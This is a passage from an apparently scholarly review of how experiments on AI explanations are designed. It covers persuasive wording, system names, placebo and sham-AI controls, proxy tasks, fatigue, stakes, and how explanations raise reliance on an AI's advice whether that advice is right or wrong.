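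Relying on the AI more often did not make participants more accurate, even though the AI was fairly accurate. According to an exploratory analysis, this was because explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones. Other exploratory results suggest that persuasive texts may do harm. The share of participants who were more accurate than the AI was about 30% with the prediction alone and 31% with a neutral explanation, compared with 23% and 24% in the two persuasive conditions, but this difference was not significant. Participants also took longest to answer after extreme explanations.

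Marusich and colleagues acknowledge that the extreme explanations were exaggerated and manipulative as well as persuasive. If reliance did drop, participants may have resisted the pressure to agree, or they may have found the style ridiculous. To tell these two reasons apart, a study would need forceful arguments in plain language and weak arguments in flowery language.

Waiting time also confounds the comparison with the prediction alone. The explanations appeared word by word, with a quarter-second pause for about one word in four, and participants could answer only when the text was complete. A 150-word explanation would take about nine seconds to appear. Participants without an explanation could answer as soon as they saw the prediction. The only significant pairwise difference in reliance was between the neutral explanation and the prediction alone, and these conditions also differed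 in forced waiting. People may have used that time to think, or they may have become impatient and accepted the prediction. Giving the prediction-only group the same wait would remove this confounder.

The display also makes the response times harder to interpret, because timing started only once the full text had appeared. Someone who decided while the words were still appearing would have a short recorded time, however long they had spent on the case.

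The paper's sample explanations also differ in format and content. For the executive, the neutral explanation is a numbered list, while the persuasive ones are ordinary paragraphs. Only the persuasive prompts asked for a "brief" explanation. Both persuasive explanations, but not the neutral one, mention that she is white and was born in the United States. An instruction about style thus changed which facts the model presented as reasons, and a participant could respond to those facts regardless of tone.

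### Words around the explanation

Participants also read a description of the system, instructions and perhaps a warning before they see any explanation. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the name for a system affects what people think of it. In the first study, the researchers gave 397 people one of ten names for a system, with no other information, and asked them to rate it. People rated a "computer program" as more familiar, more controllable and less humanlike than "artificial intelligence", and an "algorithm" as less capable than "artificial intelligence". But the name had no significant effect on whether people thought the system would do better than a human at 13 tasks, such as diagnosing illness.

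In the second study, 622 people read about a system that either assigned maintenance work or evaluated employees from recordings of their calls. The text was the same except for the name, which was one of six terms or "a manager". People considered an "algorithm" fairer than "artificial intelligence" and trusted it more. "Computer program" did not differ significantly from "artificial intelligence" on either measure. These results apply to employee evaluation because of how the paper's statistical model codes the two tasks, although the paper presents them as overall differences. For that task, average trust ranged from 2.48 to 3.67 on a seven-point scale, depending on the name. It varied less for maintenance work, from 4.60 to 5.28. The name had no significant effect on a seven-question measure of whether the procedure was just.

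Langer and colleagues also compared their results with an earlier study by Lee, who found no significant difference between people's trust in an algorithm and in a human manager to assign work. They got the same result for "computer program" and "robot", but people trusted systems described by the other four terms significantly less than the manager. They conclude that the choice of term could decide whether a replication succeeds. However, one of those four terms was "algorithm", which Lee also used, so something other than the term must have differed between the studies. Both of Langer and colleagues' studies measured only opinions. They suspect that the term matters less when people have more information about a system, and participants in most explanation studies see at least some of the system's outputs.

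People's beliefs about language models can change without much change in how much they rely on them. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed some participants a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and showed others no video. The videos had the same introduction, conclusion, narrator and visual style. Among the 470 participants, those who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities to language models than everyone else did (2.76 against 2.40 on a seven-point scale). But they reported less trust in the models' outputs than those who saw the tool video (4.31 against 4.77).

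In a second experiment, 604 people answered eight factual questions using prewritten responses from a fictional language model called Theta. The task came from Kim and colleagues, who had found that explanations increase reliance even on wrong answers. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 74% to 77% of the time, depending on which video they had seen, and the differences were not significant. A contradiction in the response had a much larger effect, reducing agreement from 85% to 62%.

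The machine video did make people more sensitive to contradictions. People who watched it agreed with 87% of consistent responses and 57% of contradictory ones. This did not necessarily improve their decisions, because Theta's answer was correct in half of the contradictory responses. The second experiment found no sign that the tool video made people follow the system more than the companion video did, although a researcher who relied on trust ratings might have expected it to.

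Warnings also affect stated trust. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared the usual one-line disclaimer with detailed messages about the risks of using language models for health information, in a study of 500 participants. The detailed messages reduced trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a moderate effect (d = −0.45), but did not make participants more confident in deciding when to use a language model. People who got the detailed messages also went through a series of cards, rated the importance of each and wrote down their thoughts, while the disclaimer group did none of this. Some of the fall in trust could therefore come from extra time spent thinking about risks, or from participants guessing what the researchers expected, rather than from the wording. The study did not measure whether anyone relied on the advice less.

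### Matching texts across conditions

Researchers can easily keep some properties the same across conditions, such as the system's name, the instructions, the disclaimer, the display speed and the choice between a list and paragraphs. Langer and colleagues recommend that researchers also report the name they used for the system, so that others can repeat the study. To keep the content constant, researchers can list the facts for each item and base every version of the explanation on that list. They can then check by hand that no version has gained or lost a fact, and use software to compare word counts and reading levels.

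Two explanation styles can have the same average length and still differ on every item, for example if one has long explanations for hard items and short ones for easy items, and the other has the reverse. It is therefore safer to match the versions item by item and rotate each item through all versions, as Steyvers and colleagues did. Using several wordings for each condition also reduces the influence of any one odd phrase on the result.

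Some properties, such as length, cannot be changed alone. Suppose a loan explanation gives two reasons in 30 words. To make a 90-word version, researchers can add new reasons, which adds information, or repeat the same two, which may make the text tedious. Both options increase the reading time. Researchers could show the short and long texts for the same amount of time, but participants with the short text would then have three times as long per word. Researchers can still compare the short version with both long ones. If repetition raises confidence as much as new reasons do, people are probably responding to the amount of text rather than the added information.

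The table lists four properties and what tends to change with them.

| Property to vary | What tends to change with it | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Amount of information, reading time | A long version that only repeats the short one |
| Expressed certainty | Reasons for and against the answer | Versions that state the certainty without reasons |
| Persuasiveness | Exaggeration, choice of facts, length | Fixed facts, with forceful and flowery language varied separately |
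| Name for the system | Beliefs about how capable and familiar it is | None, because these beliefs are part of the name's effect |

Persuasiveness and length are particularly hard to separate. Marusich and colleagues cite research by Pauli and colleagues in which prompts for different persuasive styles produced texts of very different lengths, and note that limiting a text's length can make it less persuasive.

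Expressed certainty is a special case because it can be informative. Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed their data using only the cases where the tone matched the model's internal confidence, so explanations sounded unsure when that confidence was low. Participants in these cases were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than those who had seen the ordinary explanations, although their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate.

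Suppose explanation method A sounds hesitant when the system is likely to be wrong and method B always sounds certain. Rewriting both in the same neutral tone would remove a confounder but also a real advantage of A. Researchers can test both methods in their original wording and again in a shared template. If A does better only in its original wording, its advantage comes from how it expresses its reasons. If A also does better in the template, its reasons are probably more useful than B's.

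## Effects of test cases, tasks and control conditions

Even if the researchers in the loan experiment match their explanations for format, length and tone, the panel may help only because it makes participants take the task more seriously, or the 20 applications may reward a shortcut unrelated to the panel. Whether a study can detect either problem depends on its control conditions. The size of any real benefit also depends on the items and the task, so the same explanation could look useful with one set of applications but not with another.

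### Placebo explanations

A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but carries no information about the system. For example, a panel explaining a loan decision could show bars of random length, or the reasons for a different applicant's result. If participants do just as well with the placebo as with the real explanation, the content of the real one probably did not help them.

Even empty explanations can affect people. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) cites an experiment in which people were more willing to comply with a request that came with a justification, even if it conveyed nothing meaningful. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) cites a study in which a meaningless numeric "explanation" led both AI experts and non-experts to trust an AI system too much. *Beyond Satisfaction*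 (2025) cites another in which placebo explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier.

Most of the studies in the 2018 survey nevertheless used a group without explanations as the baseline. Rong and colleagues also recommend this, but advise researchers who compare several methods to add a second baseline, such as random explanations.

### An experiment with random bar charts

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) used random bar charts as a placebo. In the study, 796 crowdworkers each made ten comparisons between two models that predict the nightly price of an Airbnb listing. Each comparison showed both models' predictions for the same listing, the predictions' errors, and a bar chart of the features supposedly important to each model's predictions. Participants had to pick the model that would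 be more accurate on new listings.

The researchers trained one model on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles, then tested both on New York listings. The New York model did better, so it was always the right choice.

Each participant saw only one of four kinds of chart, all in the same style. The ridge and lasso charts showed the models' own weights, from two forms of linear regression. The SHAP charts explained a separate black-box model, and the random charts showed made-up weights. Some participants saw models with 19 numeric features ("dense" data), and others saw models with eight more features, mostly categories such as room type ("sparse" data). This made eight groups of about 100 people each.

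| Chart | Dense: correct | Dense: difference from random charts | Sparse: correct | Sparse: difference from 50% | Sparse: difference from random charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5% | – | 60.2% | +10.2 | – |
| Ridge | 55.1% | +5.6 | 46.7% | −3.3 | −13.5 |
| Lasso | 54.1% | +4.6 | 54.3% | +4.3 | −5.9 |
| SHAP | 52.6% | +3.1 | 69.5% | +19.5 | +9.3 |

People with random charts should have scored about 50%, as they did on the dense data, but they scored 60.2% on the sparse data. Dinu and colleagues suggest that these participants picked the model with the lower displayed error, although the instructions warned that this model would not always be the better one. That shortcut gives the right answer on 5 of the 10 dense items and 6 of the 10 sparse items, which closely matches the two scores. The researchers call this account speculative and say it needs its own experiment. An experiment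 could hide the errors and test whether the score on sparse data falls to 50%.

Whatever the cause, chance (50%) is the wrong baseline for the sparse data. SHAP's score is 19.5 points above chance but only 9.3 points above the placebo, so more than half of its apparent benefit also occurred with charts that contained no information. Lasso's score is 4.3 points above chance but 5.9 points below the placebo.

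The remaining 9.3 points may not come from SHAP's explanations either, because the conditions also differed in the models participants compared. On the sparse data, the two models in the SHAP condition had test accuracy scores of 0.65 and 0.29, while those in the ridge condition had 0.61 and 0.46. The larger gap may have been easier to notice, even without a chart. On the dense data, the ridge models scored 0.448 and 0.440, so participants had almost no difference to find. The paper does not state which models the random charts accompanied. A stricter placebo would pair random charts with the same models, predictions and errors as the SHAP charts.

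### Why items varied more than people

Dinu and colleagues also estimated how much the results depended on the items and on the participants. They used an item-response model, a method from psychological testing that assigns an ability to each person and an easiness to each item. The model adds these to the effects of the experimental conditions and of the person's background, and converts the total into a probability:

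P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability + easiness + other effects))

A total of 0 gives a 50% chance of a correct answer, and a higher total gives a higher chance. The lower end of the 95% interval for the standard deviation of item easiness was 0.59. If everything else adds up to 0, an item with an easiness of 0.59 gives a 64% chance of a correct answer, and one with −0.59 gives 36%. Even this lower bound was larger than the average estimates for all other effects in the model except the effect of sparse data and the additional effect of ridge charts on sparse data.

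The suspected shortcut would explain why scores varied more between items than between people. If everyone picked the model with the lower displayed error, every participant in the dense condition would score 5 out of 10. But either everyone or no one would get a given item right, depending on whether the better model had the lower error on that listing. Real participants were less uniform, but any cue that most people respond to in the same way has a similar effect.

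Ten items are a small sample. If the shortcut had worked on one more sparse item, people who followed it would have scored 70%, about the same as the SHAP group, instead of 60%. Recruiting more participants would not have solved this, so differences between items also matter when researchers calculate sample sizes. In studies of AI advice, the share of items on which the AI is wrong matters too, because it can determine whether relying more on the AI raises or lowers accuracy.

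Researchers can reduce these problems by testing obvious shortcuts on their items before recruiting anyone. In the loan experiment, they could check how many applications a participant would get right by always approving, always following the system or looking only at income. They can then replace items until no shortcut does well, or at least report each shortcut's score.

### Placebos that mislead

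A placebo may also make people worse at a task. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested six feature attribution methods on forward simulation. Crowdworkers studied five images with a classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images, and repeated this twice with other images. They saw heatmaps only while studying, so the heatmaps could not give away answers during the test. Each participant worked in one condition, and each condition had about 30 people per set of images.

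One set showed huskies and wolves, which the classifier told apart by the background. Another showed leaves from two plant families, and the third showed red foxes and kit foxes. For the two animal sets, the researchers chose images so that the classifier was right half the time. Someone who always named the animal correctly would therefore score 50%.

The control group saw heatmaps, computed without the classifier, of the parts of each image that tend to catch the eye. The researchers included this group in case any heatmap, informative or not, made participants more engaged. The table shows the average score over the three tests.

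| Images | No explanation | Uninformative heatmap | Best attribution method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% (Grad-CAM) |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 85.0% (SmoothGrad) |
| Foxes | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% (Saliency) |

The uninformative heatmaps did not produce the benefit expected if heatmaps helped by making participants more engaged, so Grad-CAM's advantage on the huskies and wolves probably came from the content of its heatmaps. Colin and colleagues also conclude that a wrong explanation seems to be worse than none. The evidence is weak, because the group shown uninformative heatmaps did slightly better than the group without explanations on the leaves, and no reported test found the first group significantly worse on the other images.

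However, a placebo heatmap that highlights the animal could plausibly do harm by distracting participants from the snow in the background, which was the classifier's real clue. If a placebo does mislead people, a comparison with the placebo alone overstates the benefit of the real explanation. Grad-CAM's advantage was 23.9 points over the uninformative heatmap and 20.9 points over showing no explanation.

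The study is also good evidence that the choice of test cases can change which method looks best. The Saliency method was one of the two least useful on the huskies and wolves but one of the most useful on the leaves. Colin and colleagues suspect that its fine-grained heatmaps suit small details such as leaf veins better than large areas such as a background. No method helped with the foxes. The two species look alike, and a heatmap that highlights an ear doesn't show what about the ear matters. Depending on the set, a researcher who had tested only one of the three could have concluded that Grad-CAM was by far the best method or that no method worked.

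For written explanations, researchers can make a placebo by swapping texts between items. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) did this for narratives about a model's predictions. The task was to classify the size of the model's error, and every condition included the input features, SHAP values and performance metrics. One condition had no narrative, another had the narrative written for that prediction, and a third had a narrative written for a different prediction. The real and placebo narratives came from the same source, so they should have been similar in style and length.

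Accuracy was 45.0% without a narrative, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with the placebo, and none of these differences was significant. Confidence was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the placebo, and only the difference between the real narrative and none was significant. The narratives appear to have raised confidence more than accuracy. A moderate benefit to accuracy remains possible, because the estimated effect of real narratives on the odds of a correct answer ranged from a reduction of about a third to more than a doubling.

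Swapped explanations also have a weakness, because participants who notice a mismatch may distrust the whole system. For example, the panel might list long employment as a strength when the application says that the applicant has just started her first job. Researchers can limit swaps to similar cases, or ask participants afterwards whether the explanations seemed to match the applications.

### Believing that an AI is helping

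Participants may also respond to the belief that an AI is helping them, and researchers can test this with a sham AI that does nothing. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) gave people scrambled words to solve. They told participants that an AI would use their webcam to measure stress and adjust the difficulty, but no adjustment took place.

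In the second of two experiments, 75 people solved 40 puzzles with the sham AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it, and afterwards they still believed they had done better with it, but they solved 61.2% of the puzzles with the AI and 60.8% without it. The data were 7.7 times as likely if the sham AI had no effect on performance as if it had one. The first experiment, with 255 people in three groups, also found no significant difference in puzzles solved.

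Kosch and colleagues found that people who expected more from the AI tended to solve more puzzles with it than without it (r = 0.28). This does not establish that the expectation improved their performance, because the researchers did not control how much each person expected. For instance, someone who felt more alert before the AI round might both expect more from the AI and solve more puzzles in that round.

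Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, reported a small improvement in actual performance. Participants saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and had to identify it from two options. They did 200 trials with a sham AI supposedly active and 200 with it inactive. On average, they responded in 604 milliseconds with 90.07% accuracy when the AI was "active", and in 611 milliseconds with 89.35% accuracy when it was "inactive".

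The sham-AI result is weak evidence that belief in an AI improves performance. The difference in speed was only 0.12 standard deviations, which would give a p-value of about 0.36 in a simple paired comparison of the 58 people analyzed. The statistical model allowed people to differ in general speed but not in how much the sham AI affected them, which can make an effect look more certain than it is. The effect also did not depend on whether participants said afterwards that they had believed in the AI, and only 27 of 64 had fully believed in it.

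Kloft and colleagues told half of the participants that the AI had worsened performance and increased stress in earlier users, but both groups expected to do better with it. In an online follow-up with 90 people, participants who had to show they understood the negative description still expected to be faster with the AI, but no longer expected to give more correct answers. A cautious description may therefore not be enough to remove high expectations.

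For studies of explanations, these results are mainly a reason to distrust participants' ratings of their own performance. If a detailed panel makes the system look more advanced, participants may report that the panel helped them even if they made the same decisions as before.

### What each control rules out

| Control condition | What it rules out if participants do better with the real explanation | What could still explain the result |
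|---|---|---|
| No AI | That people do equally well alone | The prediction, without any help from the explanation |
| Prediction alone | That the prediction produced the whole benefit | Extra time, effort or confidence from seeing any explanation |
| Placebo explanation with the same predictions | That any similar-looking panel would help as much | Harm from a misleading placebo |
| Sham AI | That belief in AI help produced the whole benefit | The prediction, or anything else the real system provides |

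To test whether an explanation's content helps, a study needs at least two control conditions, one with the prediction alone and one with a placebo explanation added. If participants do better with the real explanation than with both controls, the content is probably useful. If they do better than with the placebo but no better than with the prediction alone, the placebo may have harmed their performance, and the study hasn't shown that the explanation helps. If the real explanation and the placebo improve results by the same amount, people probably benefit from slowing down or paying more attention, and a simpler prompt to do so might work as well.

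### Simplified tasks and real decisions

Good controls do not help if the task is a poor substitute for the decision researchers care about. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared forward simulation with actual decisions. Both experiments used the same 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right on 75% of the meals.

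In the simulation experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision experiment, 65 people saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation and made the judgment themselves. For half of the meals, the explanation showed four similar meals, and for the other half it listed the ingredients the AI had recognized.

| Measure | Simulation: similar meals | Simulation: ingredients | Decision: similar meals | Decision: ingredients |
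|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Participants who preferred it | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's outputs trusted and preferred the explanations with similar meals, while those who made decisions favored the ingredient lists on both measures. Yet the decision-makers were much better at overriding wrong recommendations when they saw similar meals. Researchers could not have found this advantage from scores on the prediction task or from the decision-makers' own preferences. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

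They suspect that mental effort explains the difference. Forward simulation forces people to study the explanation, so they prefer the one that is easier to use. In a real decision, they can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation, and a list of recognized ingredients may make the AI look competent. A small study in which 11 people made the decisions while thinking aloud fits this account. Eight preferred the similar meals, as people did in the simulation experiment, perhaps because talking about the explanations made them pay attention.

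However, the two experiments differed in more than the task. Only the simulation group knew the true fat content, and only the decision group's explanations stated the AI's recommendation. In both experiments, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanation types. The results for wrong recommendations did differ between the experiments, but each person saw only three wrong recommendations per explanation type. The study is good evidence that simplified tasks can mispredict preferences and miss an effect on over-reliance, but not that they usually do.

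Its comparison of explanations with the prediction alone is less reliable. Accuracy was 74% with explanations and 68% without them (p = 0.02). But only 19 people saw the prediction alone, and the analysis treated all 2,016 answers as if each came from a different person.

Other results differ by task. Dinu and colleagues cite Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' earlier finding that people can simulate a model better if it uses fewer features. In Dinu and colleagues' own experiment, the number of features on the chart had no detectable effect on whether people picked the more accurate model. Both studies used crowdworkers and housing prices, so the task is a likely reason for the difference, although the models and displays differed too.

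A later experiment supports the warning about ratings, because a satisfaction survey alone would have missed a difference in people's scores. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people solved chess puzzles with placebo explanations, with "actionable" explanations that gave them useful new information, or with no explanations. Those with actionable explanations scored significantly higher than those with placebos, but the two groups were about equally satisfied and rated the explanations' power similarly.

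### Long series of trials

Participants in studies of AI advice often judge 20 to 50 items in a row. If they get tired and start accepting every recommendation, a study could find over-reliance that would be rare in a job with fewer or more varied decisions. *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 47 people who read 50 short biographies and picked each person's occupation. An AI suggested an answer for each biography and was wrong on one in every five. Some participants also saw highlighted words as an explanation. About half of the conditions presented all 50 biographies in a single session, and the others split them into ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart.

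In the single session, the estimated share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted rose from about 47% in the first five biographies to 60% in the last five. They also spent less time on each biography as they went on. The researchers shuffled the order for each participant, so harder biographies at the end cannot explain the rise.

Short sessions did not reduce over-reliance. It rose at the same rate in short sessions with explanations and fell slightly in short sessions without them. If this pattern is real, the apparent harm from explanations depends on how many items a study includes. The pattern is very uncertain because each condition had only about a dozen people, and a comparison of each participant's overall over-reliance found no significant effect of session length or explanations.

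Zhang and colleagues consider the question open. Participants complained about the number of sessions, so splitting the work may have been as tiresome as doing it all at once. They may also have come to trust the AI because it was usually right, which would happen in a real job too. Shuffling the items does not lower average over-reliance, but researchers can report results for early and late items separately and check whether the explanation's effect changes.

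### Low and high stakes

Online participants usually lose little by making a mistake, so they may accept advice that a loan officer would check. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) tested whether higher stakes make people more careful. The 52 participants diagnosed an invented disease in computer-generated creatures, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right on 28 of 40 cases. The study did not include explanations.

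In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and participants could earn a bonus of £1.50, which shrank if their accuracy fell below 75%. In the raised-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening and the bonus was £4.50, but it shrank below 90%. (Everyone received £4.50 in the end.)

Johnson expected the raised-stakes group to be more accurate and to rely less on wrong advice. That group took longer to decide, but it was no more accurate and accepted more wrong advice. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer over a case were more likely to keep a correct first answer when the AI disagreed. The estimates suggest that extra time made almost no difference in the raised-stakes group.

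These results do not support the idea that low stakes explain the over-reliance found in online studies, but they are tentative. The effect on over-reliance was only just significant. The paper also reports the difference in decision time (d = 0.44) as significant, but in groups of this size that difference would normally give a p-value of about 0.12. Both groups rated the diagnoses as equally important, so the difference in stakes may have felt small. The 90% target may have mattered more, since it was far above the AI's accuracy of 70% and could have made participants doubt their own judgment. To test stakes separately, a study would need to give both groups the same accuracy target and vary only the size of the loss.

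## Trust and advice-taking as rival causes of an apparent benefit

An explanation can raise people's accuracy by making them follow the AI more often, even if it does not help them tell good advice from bad. This happens only if the AI is more accurate than they are, and the same explanation lowers their accuracy if the AI is less accurate.

In many studies, people made better decisions with explanations than without them, but still did worse than the AI alone. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that such results leave it unclear whether the explanations improved people's decision-making or persuaded them to trust the AI blindly.

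### How people weigh advice

Psychologists who study advice measure its influence on numerical estimates with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a loan officer thinks an applicant can afford to repay $100 a month. The system's estimate is $150, and she settles on $120. Her weight of advice is (120 − 100) / (150 − 100) = 0.4. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. The measure is undefined if the advice equals her first estimate and erratic if the two are close. If the system's estimate had been $101 and she had settled on $103, her weight of advice would be 3.

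The weight also doesn't show whether she was right to move. If the applicant can afford $150, she moved too little, and if he can afford only $90, she should not have moved up at all. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites Schemmer and colleagues for this criticism. When a decision has only two options, a person who disagrees with the advice can only stay (0) or switch (1), so the average weight of advice equals the switch fraction.

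People tend to discount advice, giving it less weight than their own judgment. According to the literature review in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), people revise their estimates after advice but stick too closely to their first ones. If two people are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight for advice is 0.5 on average, so anyone who gives it less could do better by giving it more. One proposed reason for discounting is that people know their own reasoning but not the advisor's. An explanation supplies the advisor's reasoning, and could therefore increase the weight people give to advice even if that reasoning is poor.

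It is hard to predict whether people start out relying on an AI too little or too much. Some experiments have found algorithm aversion, in which people follow advice less if it comes from an algorithm. Others have found the opposite, algorithm appreciation, and Krügel and colleagues also cite several that found neither. An explanation that makes people follow the AI more could help an averse group but harm an appreciative one.

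### What extra switching does to accuracy

Suppose participants answer two-option questions, see the AI's answer to each, and then give a final answer. Their first answer differs from the AI's on a share D of the questions. One of the two answers must be right whenever they differ, and the AI's is right on a share q of these questions. Suppose also that an explanation raises by δ the rate at which participants switch to the AI's answer, whether or not that answer is right.

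The extra switches affect a share Dδ of all items. Of these switches, a share q turn a wrong answer into a right one, and the remaining 1 − q turn a right answer into a wrong one. The change in accuracy is therefore

Dδq − Dδ(1 − q) = Dδ(2q − 1)

The table gives an example of this for 1,000 items, with D = 0.3 and δ = 0.2. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

| | AI right on 70% of disagreements | AI right on 40% of disagreements |
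|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 300 | 300 |
| Extra switches | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 42 | 24 |
| Right answers lost | 18 | 36 |
| Change in accuracy | +2.4 points | −1.2 points |

The explanation has the same effect on participants in both columns. A researcher would report a benefit in one and harm in the other because the columns differ in how often the AI was right when people disagreed with it.

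The share q is related to the AI's overall accuracy but distinct from it. Participants and the AI score the same on items where they agree, so the AI's overall lead over unaided participants is Dq − D(1 − q), or D(2q − 1). The change in accuracy is therefore δ times this lead. The AI leads by 12 points in the first column and trails by 6 in the second, and multiplying each difference by δ (one fifth) gives the last row.

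If participants and the AI are equally accurate, switching indiscriminately to the AI's answers should not change accuracy, so any improvement must have another cause. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) describes earlier experiments with this design, in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect predictions and did not improve performance over predictions alone. In one of these experiments, even explanations written by people had this effect on reliance.

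*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* reanalyzes an experiment in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Explanations improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong. Participants relied on the AI more than was optimal, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Their failure to tell good advice from bad reduced it more.

An explanation may increase switching to the AI's answer by different amounts when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Suppose participants initially disagree with the AI on a share D of items, and the AI is right on a share q of those. If switching rises by δ₁ when the AI is right and δ₂ when it is wrong, accuracy changes by D[qδ₁ − (1 − q)δ₂]. With D = 0.3, q = 0.7, δ₁ = 0.1 and δ₂ = 0.2, accuracy rises by 0.3 percentage points even though the explanation increases switching more when the AI is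 wrong. Researchers therefore need to report reactions to right and wrong advice separately. They can also test the same explanations on one set of items where the AI is more accurate than participants and another where it is less accurate. If accuracy rises on the first set and falls on the second, participants are probably just following the AI more often.

### Explanations of used-car prices

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this arithmetic directly in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars whether the asking price in each of 16 listings was reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave advice that was right on 75% of the listings, according to three car experts. Half the participants also saw a written explanation.

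The researchers did not record first answers, so D and q are unknown, but similar reasoning applies to how often people followed the advice. If that rate rises by the same amount, f, for correct and incorrect advice, accuracy should change by f × (0.75 − 0.25), or half of f.

Participants with explanations followed 74.6% of the correct advice, compared with 69.9% without explanations. They also followed more of the wrong advice, 62.3% compared with 60.0%. Averaged over all listings, the rate of following advice rose by 4.1 points. If it had risen equally for correct and wrong advice, accuracy would have risen by about 2 points, but it rose by 2.9. The remaining point or so may come from better judgment, but the difference between the two increases was well within chance (p = 0.40). The gain in accuracy was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.025) and would be right at the usual threshold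 in a two-sided test.

The arithmetic fits better when we compare the simplest display with the most detailed one, which added an explanation and separate assessments of the price, one based on the photographs and one on the technical data. With the detailed display, participants followed correct advice 9.6 percentage points more often and wrong advice 8.4 points more often. If both rates had risen equally, with the same average increase, accuracy would have risen by 4.7 points. It actually rose by 5.1, from 61.8% to 66.9%. Participants would have scored 75% by accepting every recommendation.

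Some of this increase came from a cue that didn't indicate whether the advice was correct. The researchers chose the listings so that the AI was no more accurate when its two assessments agreed than when they disagreed. Yet when participants could see that the assessments agreed, they followed 80.0% of the correct advice instead of 70.8%, and 75.0% of the wrong advice instead of 62.5%. Both assessments came from the same language model, so their agreement was weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent opinions.

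### Hard questions and an AI that is right half the time

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had the AI answer exactly half of the questions correctly. Their 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They saw prewritten responses from Theta, the fictional language model that Chen and colleagues later used in their video experiment. Some responses contained only an answer, and others added an explanation, three links to sources, or both. Participants saw each of these four types once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, and did not know how accurate Theta was.

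The table shows how often they gave the same answer as Theta. Accuracy is calculated from the results for right and wrong answers, which were equally common.

| Response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

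Explanations raised agreement in all four comparisons, by an average of 7.7 points, while accuracy rose by 3.2 points without sources and fell by 1.1 points with them. This is close to what would happen if explanations only made people agree more, and equally so for right and wrong answers, which would leave accuracy unchanged. Without sources, participants also rated the justification in explanations almost identically for right and wrong answers, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7.

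The same reactions to explanations would have affected accuracy differently if Theta had been right more or less often. On average, explanations raised agreement with Theta by 8.75 points when it was right and 6.65 points when it was wrong. With the same increases in agreement, explanations would have raised accuracy by about 5.7 points if Theta had been right on 80% of the questions, and lowered it by about 3.6 points if Theta had been right on only 20%.

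Sources, by contrast, raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones when there was no explanation. A general increase in trust cannot explain this pattern. But only 119 of the 308 participants clicked on a source, and the benefit of sources was smaller when there was also an explanation. Kim and colleagues did not test whether people read sources less carefully when they already had an explanation.

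The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions. They wrote 32 based on two children's books of surprising facts and kept 12 that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly. Guessing would be right half the time, so these questions tended to mislead people. This is probably why participants who saw only an answer agreed more with Theta when it was wrong. Agreement with wrong answers also had less room to rise, which may partly explain why explanations increased it by only 4.6 points in the comparison without sources. We can therefore learn little from the exact percentages about everyday questions, on which people often have some useful knowledge. The experiment is still good evidence that people can find an explanation convincing without getting much better at judging the answer.

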